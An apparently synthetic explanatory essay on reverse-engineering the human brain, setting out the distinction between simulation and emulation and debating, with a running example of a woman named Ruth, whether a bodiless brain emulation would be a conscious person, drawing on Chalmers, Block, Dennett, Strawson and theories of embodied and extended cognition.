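# Reverse-engineering the human brain and the role of the body in the mind

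## What does reverse-engineering a brain mean, and what counts as a body?

To reverse-engineer something is to take it apart to learn how it works, often in order to build another. For a human brain, this means identifying its components (chiefly nerve cells, or neurons, and the connections between them), finding out how each one responds to the others, and building an artificial system whose parts respond in the same way. Nobody has done this yet. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the result would be a person without a body, a person with a new kind of body, or not a person at all.

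What it means to reverse-engineer a brain depends partly on how much of the mind is in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, traditional cognitive science treats the brain as a computer and the seat of thought, while the rest of the body supplies it with signals and carries out its instructions. Embodied cognition is a family of views that give the body a larger role. Gallagher writes in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* that its theorists think processes both inside and outside the nervous system, and the body's interactions with its surroundings, play important roles in cognition. If they are right, a perfect copy of a brain might reproduce only part of what does the thinking. Some of the disagreement between the two camps, though, is about the meaning of words, mainly "simulation", "body" and "disembodied".

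### Taking a brain apart

In a 2015 post for the Ethics Blog, Michele Farisco, a philosopher who worked in the European Human Brain Project, described reverse-engineering as dissecting a working system into physical parts or subsystems and then reconstructing it virtually. Farisco doubted that this method suits brains. A gearbox behaves much the same on a workbench as in a car, but the parts of a brain change their behaviour according to what the other parts are doing, and effects are not proportional to their causes. Farisco also wrote that "the brain" does not exist, only billions of particular brains that are similar but not the same, so a model of brains in general may lose what is specific to any one of them.

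The worry about interacting parts is a stronger objection to studying each part alone and adding up the results than to modeling the interactions too. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, proposed modeling both the parts and their interactions. The plan requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and local update rules, which give each part's next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. It does not require a theory of what the whole brain is doing. If rhythmic activity across many neurons turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders don't know what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted the odd consequence that people might copy a brain completely without knowing how it gives rise to consciousness or intelligence.

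### Simulation and emulation

A copy can match a brain's behaviour or it can match the way the brain produces the behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom took their terms for this from computer science. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics as well, at some suitable level of description. They also gave a more formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*, and changes from one moment to the next like this:

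*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

Here *f* is the rule that moves the system from state to state and *g* is the rule that turns states into outputs. A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* except for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling makes emulation by a computer possible, because a voltage in a neuron can become a number in memory as long as the numbers change in the same way as the voltages.

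Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation of a person would then have to do something that person might well have done, even if it differed from what they actually did.

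Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopted the same distinction and illustrated it with a hypothetical language model trained on a diary that a woman called Ruth had kept for forty years. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce Ruth's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that Ruth never wrote down, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of Ruth's brain would retrieve the memory from the trace it left there, or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues argued that the two differ because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

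The diary model is a rather poor simulation, since it stops matching Ruth's answers as soon as the questions go beyond what the diary covers. But even a perfect simulation might not be an emulation. If a program looked up every answer Ruth would ever give in an impossibly large table, its answers would always match hers, but nothing in it would correspond to the steps by which she remembers or decides.

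Both definitions refer to a level of detail, and the choice of level matters a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells. An emulation can safely ignore details below a given level only if they don't affect what happens above it, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Turbulent fluids don't meet this condition, but computers do, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring its electric currents. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it an open question which biological details a faithful brain emulation needs.

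### From full emulation to borrowed principles

"Brain-based AI" here means any artificial system whose design comes from a brain. Such systems range from full emulations, which copy a brain in detail and may do so without their builders understanding how it works, to systems that use only an idea or two from neuroscience.

Zanichelli and colleagues proposed a scale from simulation to emulation that rates a model on seven features, including how accurate its wiring is, how many of the neurons it includes, how its connections change with experience, and whether it models neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons behave. The scale runs from models with random wiring, a single type of neuron and fixed connections to models with a complete and verified connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them), many cell types, and connections that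 grow and die back. They use "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must have to count as an emulation, and note that reaching this minimum does not make a model accurate. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons.

Size alone does not move a model far up this scale. Researchers have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but with much simplified biology. Some models of the fruit fly have a tiny fraction of the neurons but are closer to emulation because they use the fly's real wiring.

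The popular phrase "digital twin" blurs these differences. In the strict sense given by IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), a digital twin recreates one particular brain and can learn, adapt and respond as the original would. Stanford University's new Digital Brain Project uses the phrase differently. Its team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). One of the project's main instruments is functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen and blood flow. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this technique cannot pick out single neurons or provide the detail that emulation requires. The Stanford model would therefore resemble the diary model, but with much richer data, drawn from about a hundred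 people.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some properties of neurons, copy less of the brain. So do ordinary artificial neural networks, in which simple units excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections. By this loose standard, most present-day AI is distantly based on the brain. An argument that a full emulation of Ruth would be conscious, or would be Ruth, gives little reason to think the same of a system that shares only weighted connections with her brain.

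### What "disembodied" and "body" can mean

Ruth is thirsty and reaches for a cup of hot tea. Her brain sends signals down the spinal cord, her muscles contract, and her fingers touch the cup. Nerves in her skin send back signals of pressure and heat, and she shifts her grip to the handle. Now suppose engineers are running an emulation of her brain on a computer. People tend to call such an emulation disembodied, but they may mean any of several things.

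They may mean that it has no physical basis, like a soul or a ghost. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on the subject, *Embodied Cognition* (2011), points out that even he denied that the mind sits in the body merely "like a pilot in a ship". More modestly, they may mean that it has no body beyond the brain, like the brain kept alive in a vat that philosophers often imagine. Or they may mean that it has no felt body, which is to say no sense of having limbs, a heartbeat or a place in the room. People can have a body part without feeling it, as when an arm goes to sleep, and can feel movements their body isn't making, as when they dream of running.

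"Body" is just as ambiguous. In the most familiar sense, Ruth's body is a living organism, which feeds, repairs itself and can die. In a looser sense, a functional body is whatever keeps a system going and lets it control its own sensing and acting, regardless of material. A robot's frame, sensors and battery might qualify. A third sense is the body as the brain represents it, the running record of where Ruth's limbs are and what state she is in. This represented body can differ from the living one. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, give the example of a blind person with a white cane, whose brain comes to process arm and cane together as part of the person.

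Theorists of embodied cognition differ over which of these bodies they mean. Newen and Gallagher call a mental process weakly embodied if it depends on the parts of the brain that deal with sensing and moving, and strongly embodied if it depends on features of the body outside the brain, such as posture or the workings of the gut. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's version of embodiment is weak. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lawrence Shapiro objected that a brain in a well-equipped vat could have all the bodily representations Goldman appeals to. Goldman partly conceded, replying that the states of such a brain might not be about the same things, since what a representation is about may depend on what it interacts with.

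So the computer running Ruth's brain model is disembodied in some of these senses and not in others. It has chips, wiring and a power supply, and the model stops without them. Engineers could move the model to another machine, which makes it seem immaterial, but it always needs some machine. The model lacks a body beyond the brain unless somebody provides one. It is harder to say whether it lacks a felt body. An accurate emulation would include Ruth's representation of her own arms and legs, so if it had experiences at all, it might feel as though it had arms.

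### Four ways to copy Ruth

How much of a body the engineers provide can vary, and four cases mark out the range.

They might run the brain model with no body. It issues the command to reach for the tea, and nothing comes back.

Researchers might give the brain model a virtual body in a virtual room. In the loop Sandberg and Bostrom describe, a body simulator would convert the model's motor signals into movements of a simulated arm. An environment simulator would calculate that the hand had touched a hot cup and send this result to the body simulator, which would turn it into signals like those from nerves in the skin. The brain model would then respond, and the cycle would repeat.

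With a robot, the tea and the cup are real, so the body simulator only has to translate between neural signals and the robot's motors and sensors. The computer could be in another building.

Lastly, they might model the whole organism, with Ruth's blood, hormones and organs as well as her brain and limbs. This is the only model in which the thirst has its usual kind of cause, because the modelled blood can run short of water. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an "organism simulation" that covers nervous control, bodily state and surroundings. They use "simulation" more loosely there, for a model based on data about a species rather than an individual.

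| Case | Living organism? | Functional body? | Represented body? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No body | No | Only the hardware that keeps it running | Carried over from Ruth's brain |
| Virtual body | No | Yes, within a virtual world | Carried over, then updated by the virtual limbs |
| Robot | No | Yes, in the physical world | Carried over, then adjusted to the robot's limbs |
| Whole organism | A model of one | Yes, within a virtual world | Carried over, with the closest match to Ruth's own body |

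The right-hand column assumes that the emulation is accurate enough to preserve what Ruth's brain recorded about her body.

### What the body might contribute

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of, much as anything that holds a door open can serve as a doorstop. For a functionalist, thirst is roughly whatever state arises from a lack of water and sends Ruth towards the tea. Computational functionalism adds that the functions that matter are computations, which a suitable computer could carry out as well as a brain could. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that an emulation with experiences requires a similar assumption, that different physical states can realise the same mental state. They thought an emulation that merely behaved like a person did not require such a strong assumption. The body can still matter under functionalism,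 even though its material does not. If part of what thirst does is keep a body supplied with water, then nothing in a brain model without a body does everything that thirst does.

The experiences in question involve phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like for Ruth to feel the heat of the cup, and presumably nothing it is like to be the cup. Creature consciousness means being conscious at all, rather than having a particular experience. Ruth loses it under a general anaesthetic, but if she only burns her tongue and cannot taste the tea, she loses one experience and remains conscious. The body might matter to particular experiences but not to creature consciousness. Ruth may need a hand to feel heat in the usual way, but it does not follow that she needs one to be conscious.

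Supporters of embodied cognition have made both causal and constitutive claims about the body's role in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both cause a scone to rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone, so its role is constitutive as well as causal. Newen and Gallagher similarly point out that a car with an empty tank is still a car, whereas having a motor is part of what it is to be one. If Ruth's body is to her mind as the oven is to the scone, another source of the right signals could replace it. If it is more like the baking powder, a model of her brain alone leaves out part of what makes up her mind, even if the model receives the right signals.

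The mind is not a single thing either, since the word covers everything from remembering and wanting to perceiving and feeling. Consciousness is the part that involves experience. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and pursue goals, with or without experience. Personhood involves being someone, with a point of view, a life that continues over time and a standing among other people. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of what an emulation might achieve has separate entries for filling a human social role, such as doing somebody's job, for having the subjective states the original brain would have had, and for being a continuation of the original person. They remarked that it is not obvious how the three relate, and left all of them aside. Consciousness, intelligence and personhood may each depend on the body differently. Working out a chess move doesn't seem to need an arm, but feeling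 thirsty may need something that can run short of water. So someone could consistently hold that a bodiless copy of Ruth would be intelligent but not conscious, or conscious but still not Ruth.

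## Why might a copied brain be a person without a body?

Suppose engineers scan Ruth's brain and run an emulation of it with no body attached, robotic or virtual. An argument for calling the result a person goes like this:

1. The activity of Ruth's brain settles what she thinks, feels and remembers.
2. A faithful emulation preserves whatever it is about that activity that settles these things.
3. The rest of Ruth's body only provides her brain with inputs and carries out its outputs.
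4. So an emulation of her brain, running without a body, would be a person.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. It also assumes that anything with a person's psychology is a person, which the philosopher P.F. Strawson gave reasons to doubt.

*Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of whole brain emulation, presents the step from copying a brain to copying a mind as a hypothesis. The software would recreate a functional isomorph of the original brain, meaning a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern, and this would replicate the original's psychological features. Nobody has emulated a human brain to test this, so the support comes from thought experiments and from what neuroscientists know about ordinary brains.

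### Is brain activity enough?

The brainbound view is that the right brain activity is enough for an experience, whatever the rest of the body is doing. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known statement of this view in a 2005 review of a book by Alva Noë. Noë holds that perceiving is something a whole animal does, not something that happens inside it. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) gives the example of a blind person who taps around a cluttered space and perceives it bit by bit through skilful movement. If seeing also works this way, a creature needs a body like ours to perceive as we do.

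Block replied that Noë had confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote Block's more exact version, which concerns the "minimal supervenience base" of experience. Experience supervenes on brain activity if there can be no difference in experience without some difference in brain activity. The minimal base is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the experience, and Block claims that nothing outside the brain belongs to this base. Ruth's fingers on the hot cup cause her to feel heat, but she would feel the same heat if her brain got into the same state in some other way. Block accepted the rather extreme consequence that if drifting particles happened to form a brain in the right state, with no body, that brain would have the experience too.

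The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made much the same claim in *Being No One* (2003). At any moment, Metzinger wrote, some minimal set of neural events is sufficient for what a person is conscious of. If all the properties of those events stay the same, so does the experience, even if the outside world changes a lot. A brain in a vat, given the right stimulation, could therefore have exactly the same experience as someone reading Metzinger's book.

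There is some evidence that a copied brain might be a person without a body. Thompson and Cosmelli quote the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain that vary with conscious experience in both content and timing. The brain represents every part of the body that we can feel, and damage to the relevant areas removes the feeling, whereas pain in a limb can continue after the limb is gone. The philosopher Andy Clark argued that if experience depends on groups of neurons firing together to within a millisecond, the body is too slow to take part. It can drive the process, but the process itself has to happen in the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that the eye isn't too slow, because light gets through it and into the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity.

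I find Prinz's evidence more persuasive than Clark's, but it concerns particular experiences.

The people in these studies are already awake and conscious, so the results bear much less on creature consciousness. Thompson and Cosmelli think an explanation of creature consciousness must include a living body as well as a brain.

Block's claim is also narrower than the argument requires, because it covers only what an experience is like. Block allowed that the brain made of drifting particles would not have states that represent the same things as ours. It might have an experience just like remembering a childhood kitchen, but there would be no kitchen it was remembering. An emulation of Ruth has a stronger claim to remember a real kitchen, because a chain of causes runs from that kitchen through her brain and the scan to the emulation's memory. But if an emulation with no senses has a new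 thought, such as "this cup is hot", it is not clear which cup the thought could be about.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Ruth's neurons are living cells, and the emulation would run on silicon. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that the change of material makes no difference to experience. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defended organizational invariance, the principle that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has experiences just like them. Functional organization means the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, which is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to keep.

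Chalmers begins by supposing the principle false and imagining a silicon duplicate of himself, Robot, that has his functional organization but no experiences. Chalmers is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. He then imagines replacing one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job, using tiny transducers to convert the signals of neighbouring cells into digital form and back again. When a neighbouring neuron is also replaced, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the transducers between them can be removed. The replacements continue until no neurons remain and the result is a copy of Robot. His behaviour never changes, because each chip does what the neuron it replaced did.

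On the starting assumption, his vivid experience has gone by the end. It might vanish all at once, when a single neuron is replaced. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, because it would involve a break in the laws of nature unlike any other, at an arbitrary point. Or it might fade. Then someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees a tepid pink while sincerely reporting bright red, and complains of a throbbing headache when he has only a twinge. Joe reasons as well as anybody, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely too. If experience neither vanishes nor fades, Robot has it after all.

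John Searle had imagined the gradual replacement of neurons with chips differently. Midway through, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the system has no place for this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are having the new thoughts.

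Robot might still have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines a silicon backup for one small part of his brain and a switch between the two. If silicon made that much difference, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again while he was looking at it, and he wouldn't notice.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a reply for people who think consciousness requires neurons. Suppose that the experience of the game is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is liquid H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is no sharp line between a brain and something else. In the middle of the series, there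 may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original vivid experience of the game, and he definitely has no other experience of it. So he isn't misreporting a dim experience, and no single replacement switches his experience off. Mogensen grants that both assumptions, about vagueness and about whole-brain patterns, are controversial. His reply shows that someone can deny that Robot has experience without believing in Joe's strange mistakes, but it doesn't show that Robot lacks experience.

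A chip also might not be able to do everything a neuron does. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations and receptor densities in the state of the brain's network. If silicon can't reproduce enough of that state, Chalmers's principle may still be true, but it won't help anyone build an emulation.

A computer running an emulation might update the neurons in turn rather than have a separate chip for each one. Chalmers extends his series to a similar case by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take on each other's tasks and keep written records until one of them does all the work. He expects the experiences to survive as long as the pattern of causes does. Critics find it absurd that such systems could be conscious. Block had described the population of China organised to act as a brain, and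 Searle a system of water pipes. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce consciousness, even though that seems just as odd.

The main limitation of Chalmers's argument for the question of disembodiment is that he stipulates that the changing brain stays connected to a body throughout, receiving its signals and moving its muscles. If the argument works, Ruth would be conscious with a silicon brain in her own head, but it doesn't follow that the silicon brain would be conscious if surgeons took it out and connected it to nothing. Replacing her muscles and gut as well would give her an artificial body, which is different from having none.

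### Is the body only a source of signals?

The case for a bodiless person also depends on treating the body as a source of inputs and a target for outputs. Pace (2005), in *Action in Perception*, a review of Noë's book, describes a similar traditional picture in which perception supplies thought and action with input but is not a kind of thought or action. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, defends a version of this picture against seven lines of evidence from Noë's book and holds that the link between vision and action is causal, not constitutive.

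Even if Prinz is right, the brain may still need inputs, whatever their source. Metzinger's brain in a vat has the right experiences because it receives the right stimulation, so the example supports the case for an emulation that receives artificial signals more than the case for one that receives none.

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year flagship funded by the European Union, made these questions practical because one of its stated goals was to simulate the human brain. *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project* (Greguric, 2017) is a 2015 interview with the project's spokesman. Walker said that the team had made a draft reconstruction of 30,000 neurons from a rat's cortex and would attempt a human brain by 2023, though not one faithful in every respect. He was confident that the models would reproduce the neural states that go with consciousness in people and animals, such as synchronised activity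 across the brain. He said he didn't even know how to test whether this would make the models conscious.

The philosopher Daniel Lim discussed personhood in a 2014 article on brain simulation. Scientists raised the issue too. According to The McGill Daily, Albert Gjedde, a former director of a brain imaging centre, asked the project's Henry Markram whether anyone would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. Markram replied that its rights were a topic for the project's ethics section.

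Dudai, a neuroscientist, and Evers, a philosopher, both researchers on the project, questioned whether a brain model could leave out the body. Their paper *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014) examined what simulation means in brain research and what scientists should expect of it. According to *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014), an Uppsala University summary on Medical Xpress, they stressed that a brain is always the result of an individual's experiences so far, and that much of this experience comes from interacting with the rest of the body and with other people. Evers called including this experience in a simulation "a daunting task". According to the Ethics Blog, she thinks a brain simulation is too limited unless it starts from the brain's constant interaction with surroundings that keep changing it.

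This is partly a point about the past, and a sufficiently detailed scan of Ruth's brain would include the effects of what has happened to her. The point about continuing interaction is more of a problem for a bodiless emulation, because Ruth's brain has never gone a minute without signals from her body, and an exact copy might not keep working normally without them. Dudai and Evers left open whether a simulated brain would be conscious. A computer might be conscious if organisation alone is enough, but not if consciousness requires biological matter.

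### Where would the person be?

A person without a body would seem to lack a location. Dennett (1978) wrote a story about this, *Where Am I?*. The narrator, also called Dennett, has to recover a warhead whose radiation harms only brains, so surgeons move his brain to a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. They assure him that they are merely stretching the nerves. When he goes to look at his brain, he tries to think "here I am, in the vat", but he can't, and he still seems to himself to be outside the vat, looking in.

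He names his brain Yorick and his body Hamlet, and considers three answers to the question of where he is. The first is that he is wherever Hamlet is, but if Tom and Dick swapped brains, Tom would be the one with Dick's old body, so a person can leave his body. The second is that he is wherever Yorick is, but if he robbed a bank in California, the state could hardly punish him by locking up Yorick's vat while Hamlet went free. The third is that he is wherever his point of view is, but workers who handle dangerous materials with remote-controlled arms can feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber when they are outside it. He later decides that he is in two places at once, and finds that the question no longer seems so important.

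Then, when he is a mile underground, the radio links fail one after another. He goes deaf, loses his voice and goes blind, and when the last link breaks he finds it natural to think of himself as disembodied in Houston. He panics, but without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline. Technicians play him Brahms through his auditory nerve and eventually give him a new body. They tell him that a computer duplicate of his brain, Hubert, has been running in step with Yorick all along. He can switch control of his body between the two and feel no difference, until the two stop matching and the one without control spends two weeks experiencing what the body does without being able to direct it.

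An emulation of Ruth in a robot would likewise have its point of view in one place and its hardware in another. With a virtual body, it would seem to itself to be in a simulated room. With no body, it would have no view of its surroundings, and the best answer might be that it was wherever the computer was, though it couldn't tell where that was. This is strange, but it isn't much of a reason to deny that the emulation is a person, since people can be lost, or have their brain and body in different places as in Dennett's case, without ceasing to exist.

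The story is weaker evidence that such a person is possible, because Hubert works as well as Yorick only because Dennett wrote it that way. Some details even count against treating the body as only a source of nerve signals. The radio links replace the narrator's nerves but not his bloodstream, so alcohol never reaches his brain and he can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk. When aspirin doesn't help his sprained wrist, he has to ask Houston to give codeine to the brain in the vat.

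### Strawson's objection

Dennett's narrator starts with a mind and wonders which body, if any, it belongs to. Strawson thought this was the wrong place to start. In his 1958 paper "Persons", he concluded that the concept of a person is logically primitive, meaning that we can't build it out of the separate concepts of a mind and a body (quoted in Klempner, 2017, *P.F. Strawson’s critique of Hume’s bundle theory of the ‘self’*). "Ruth weighs sixty kilos" and "Ruth is thirsty" are both about the same person, who is neither a body with a mind added nor a mind that happens to have a body. Strawson later called a person "one two-sided thing" (quoted in Philosophy Now).

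*Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis* examines his argument, which starts from what it takes to think of an experience as one's own. Ruth can think of a pain as hers only if she understands what it would be for somebody else to have one. That requires her to be able to pick out other subjects of experience, which she does by their bodies. She couldn't pick out a pure consciousness, because she would have no way to tell which one it was, or whether there was one or a thousand. So anything she ascribes experiences to, including herself, must also have bodily characteristics. *Strawson's Concept of Person* quotes his conclusion that the idea of a pure individual consciousness can be at best secondary, and that we have to explain it through the idea of a person.

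In *'Persons' and Persons*, Snowdon calls some of the argument's main claims dubious, though he credits Strawson with an accurate and insightful description. The argument also depends on Strawson's general approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* (2009), he assumed that we can't avoid using the core concepts of common sense, including the concept of a person, and that we don't have to justify them by reducing them to science. Someone less attached to common sense could reply that people formed the concept of a person in a world without emulations and might revise it if emulations existed.

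Strawson was also arguing against the Cartesian soul, and an emulation is not a soul. Other people could identify it by its hardware, which has a weight and a location. But an emulation is only loosely tied to its hardware. Engineers could move it to another machine overnight or run ten emulations on the same machine, and if the computer weighs forty kilos, it would be odd to conclude that the emulation does too. On Strawson's view, a bodiless emulation would probably still count as a person, but only in a derivative way, because it came from someone with a body.

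### Three verdicts

Someone who accepts the brainbound view and Chalmers's principle, and who regards a computer as mere life support, can conclude that the emulation is a person without a body. This conclusion is most plausible if artificial signals replace the ones that Ruth's body used to send.

Others would say that whatever sends those signals is a body, so the emulation is a person with a new one. Thompson and Cosmelli similarly argue that any vat able to keep a brain working properly would be a substitute body. The claim that an emulation has a body is easy to accept if it controls a robot, fairly easy to accept if it has virtual limbs, and hard to accept if it has only a processor and a power supply.

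People can deny that the emulation is a person for different reasons, and those reasons affect how they should judge other cases. If consciousness requires living cells, and being a person requires consciousness, then giving the emulation a robot body won't make it a person. If the only obstacle is that it cannot sense or act, a robot body might be enough. Someone who thinks a person has to be a living human being could accept that the emulation is conscious and intelligent and still deny that it is a person, with or without a robot body.

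## What do theories of embodied cognition say the body does?

In the case for a bodiless person, Ruth's body only supplies signals, which something else could supply instead. Most theorists of embodied cognition think the body does more than that, but they disagree about how much. The mildest view is that an emulation of Ruth's brain would already contain everything about her body that matters to how she thinks. On the most demanding views, even a robot controlled by a perfect emulation of her brain might lack part of her mind.

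### Bodily formats in the brain

People who write about embodiment often fail to distinguish the claim that the body itself plays a large part in thinking from the claim that the brain's representations of the body do. In *The Bodily Formats Approach to Embodied Cognition*, Goldman defends the second. He and Frédérique de Vignemont start from the idea that the brain holds information in several formats, much as a computer stores pictures and text differently. Some of these formats serve to represent the body from the inside. The systems for touch, pain and temperature use them, as do the areas that send commands to the muscles.

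Goldman counts an act of cognition as embodied if and only if it uses an internal bodily format to help with some task, whatever the task is. Feeling an itch qualifies, and understanding a sentence might too. He rejects defining embodied thoughts as thoughts about a body, since Ruth can think about somebody else's broken leg. Limiting the definition to thoughts about one's own body doesn't work either, because she can look at her arm in the same way that she looks at a table.

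Some of Goldman's evidence comes from Friedemann Pulvermüller's laboratory, where people silently read action words while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Words about the face, arms and legs activated the corresponding parts of the brain's motor areas. In another experiment that Goldman cites, people recalled more positive memories while moving marbles upwards and more negative ones while moving them downwards. Goldman's explanation is that evolution tends to reuse old circuits because building new ones takes more resources.

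Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected that activity might spread to the motor areas only after the brain has worked out what a word means. They also doubted that movement or sensation could supply the meaning of "entropy" or "patience". Goldman's definition requires bodily formats only to help, not to supply meanings. But if the motor activity is merely a side effect of understanding a word, it isn't helping, and the example doesn't support him.

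Bodily formats are in the brain, so a faithful emulation of Ruth would have them. Goldman allows that creatures made of something other than neurons could have them too. Oddly, this means that an emulation with no body could have embodied thoughts, while a robot that lacked these formats could not, however well it used its arms. Giving the emulation a virtual body, a robot or a model of the whole organism would affect what its new thoughts were about, but its thinking would already be embodied. Shapiro complained that this sort of theory loses what was exciting about embodied cognition, and Goldman replied that "excitement isn't everything, especially in science."

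### Thinking with eyes and paper

An experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues suggests a larger role for the body. They asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen by moving one block at a time from a store. People looked at the original pattern far more often than the researchers might have expected, including before and after they picked up a block. They seemed to get the block's colour from one glance and its position from another. To check, the researchers changed the colours of blocks while people were looking elsewhere, and people missed most of the changes. People were leaving the information on the screen and moving their eyes to get it when they needed it, rather than memorising the pattern.

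*Pressing the Flesh* (Clark, 2008) uses this experiment to illustrate extended functionalism, the claim that the body is a tool for building larger functional systems, and that parts of the mind depend on these systems as wholes. Clark also imagines an accountant, Ada, who works quickly through long tables of figures by jotting intermediate results on a pad and looking back at them. Her brain never holds all the numbers at once. If mental processes are whatever does a certain job, as functionalists think, and Ada's brain, hand and pad do that job together, then it seems arbitrary to count only her brain as part of the process.

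The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think arguments like this often commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something outside the brain is part of a mental process because the process constantly depends on it. The pad might help Ada think without being part of her thinking.

Wheeler, in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, supports extended functionalism but agrees that causal dependence isn't enough. He relies instead on the parity principle, which Clark and Chalmers illustrated with a man named Otto. Otto has mild Alzheimer's and always carries a notebook in which he writes useful facts. When someone asks him where the Museum of Modern Art is, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga remembers it. Under the parity principle, we should count the notebook's contribution as part of Otto's thinking if we would count it as such had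 it happened in his head.

Critics reply that a notebook is very different from human memory. Memories can blend and interfere with one another, for example, which written addresses don't do. Wheeler answers that we should compare Otto's use of his notebook with an identical process inside a head, rather than with Inga's memory. This seems fair, but we still need to know which processes in a head count as cognitive. Adams and Aizawa call a criterion for this a "mark of the cognitive". Wheeler tentatively proposes one from early AI research, that a system thinks if it manipulates symbols in a suitably organised way, according to language-like rules. A supporter of embodied cognition who rejects computational theories of mind could hardly accept that. So Adams and Aizawa defeat the quick argument from dependence, but extended functionalism might still be true if someone can defend a good enough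 account of cognition.

If it is true, an emulation of Ruth with no body would lack whatever parts of her thinking run through her eyes, hands and notes. But engineers could provide substitutes for those eyes, hands and notes. Clark proposes that, for cognitive science, a body is whatever serves as the place where willed actions first affect the world and where sensing and acting meet, and lets a thinker use outside aids. He allows virtual bodies, bodies in scattered pieces and several bodies for one mind. On this view, a virtual body or a robot could be enough, and a model of the whole organism would include more than the mind needs.

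It might still not be Ruth's mind. In *Mind-upload*, Cappuccio argues that the main problem with moving a mind to a digital device is the assumption that a mind reduced to a formal pattern would still be one particular mind that we could identify and tell apart from others. Cappuccio considers this a bigger problem than the assumption of functionalism. If two computers ran the same pattern, for example, the pattern alone wouldn't settle whether there were two minds or one. Cappuccio also asks whether supporters of embodiment can refute this assumption.

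### Could a snake have a human mind?

Clark contrasts extended functionalism with the constitutive contribution claim, which is that specific details of the human body, or of how we move and use it, directly make up part of at least some of our mental states. Both give the body an important role, and someone could accept both. But they can conflict over whether a creature with a very different body could have a mind like ours.

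Suppose a snake-like creature called Adder lies on a large touch-screen. Its wriggles make symbols appear, and it reads them by touch. Adder follows the same accounting procedure as Ada, storing the same things in memory and the same things outside it. Another creature, Odder, does some steps in its head that Ada and Adder do externally. According to extended functionalism, all three could be in the same mental states as far as accounting is concerned. But if Ada's hands and eyes are part of her mental states, Adder can't be in those same states.

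Clark doesn't think it always works to compromise by saying that the three do the same accounting but have different experiences while they do it. If experiences also depend on functional organisation, a difference in later processing might cancel out a difference in the senses and leave the experience the same.

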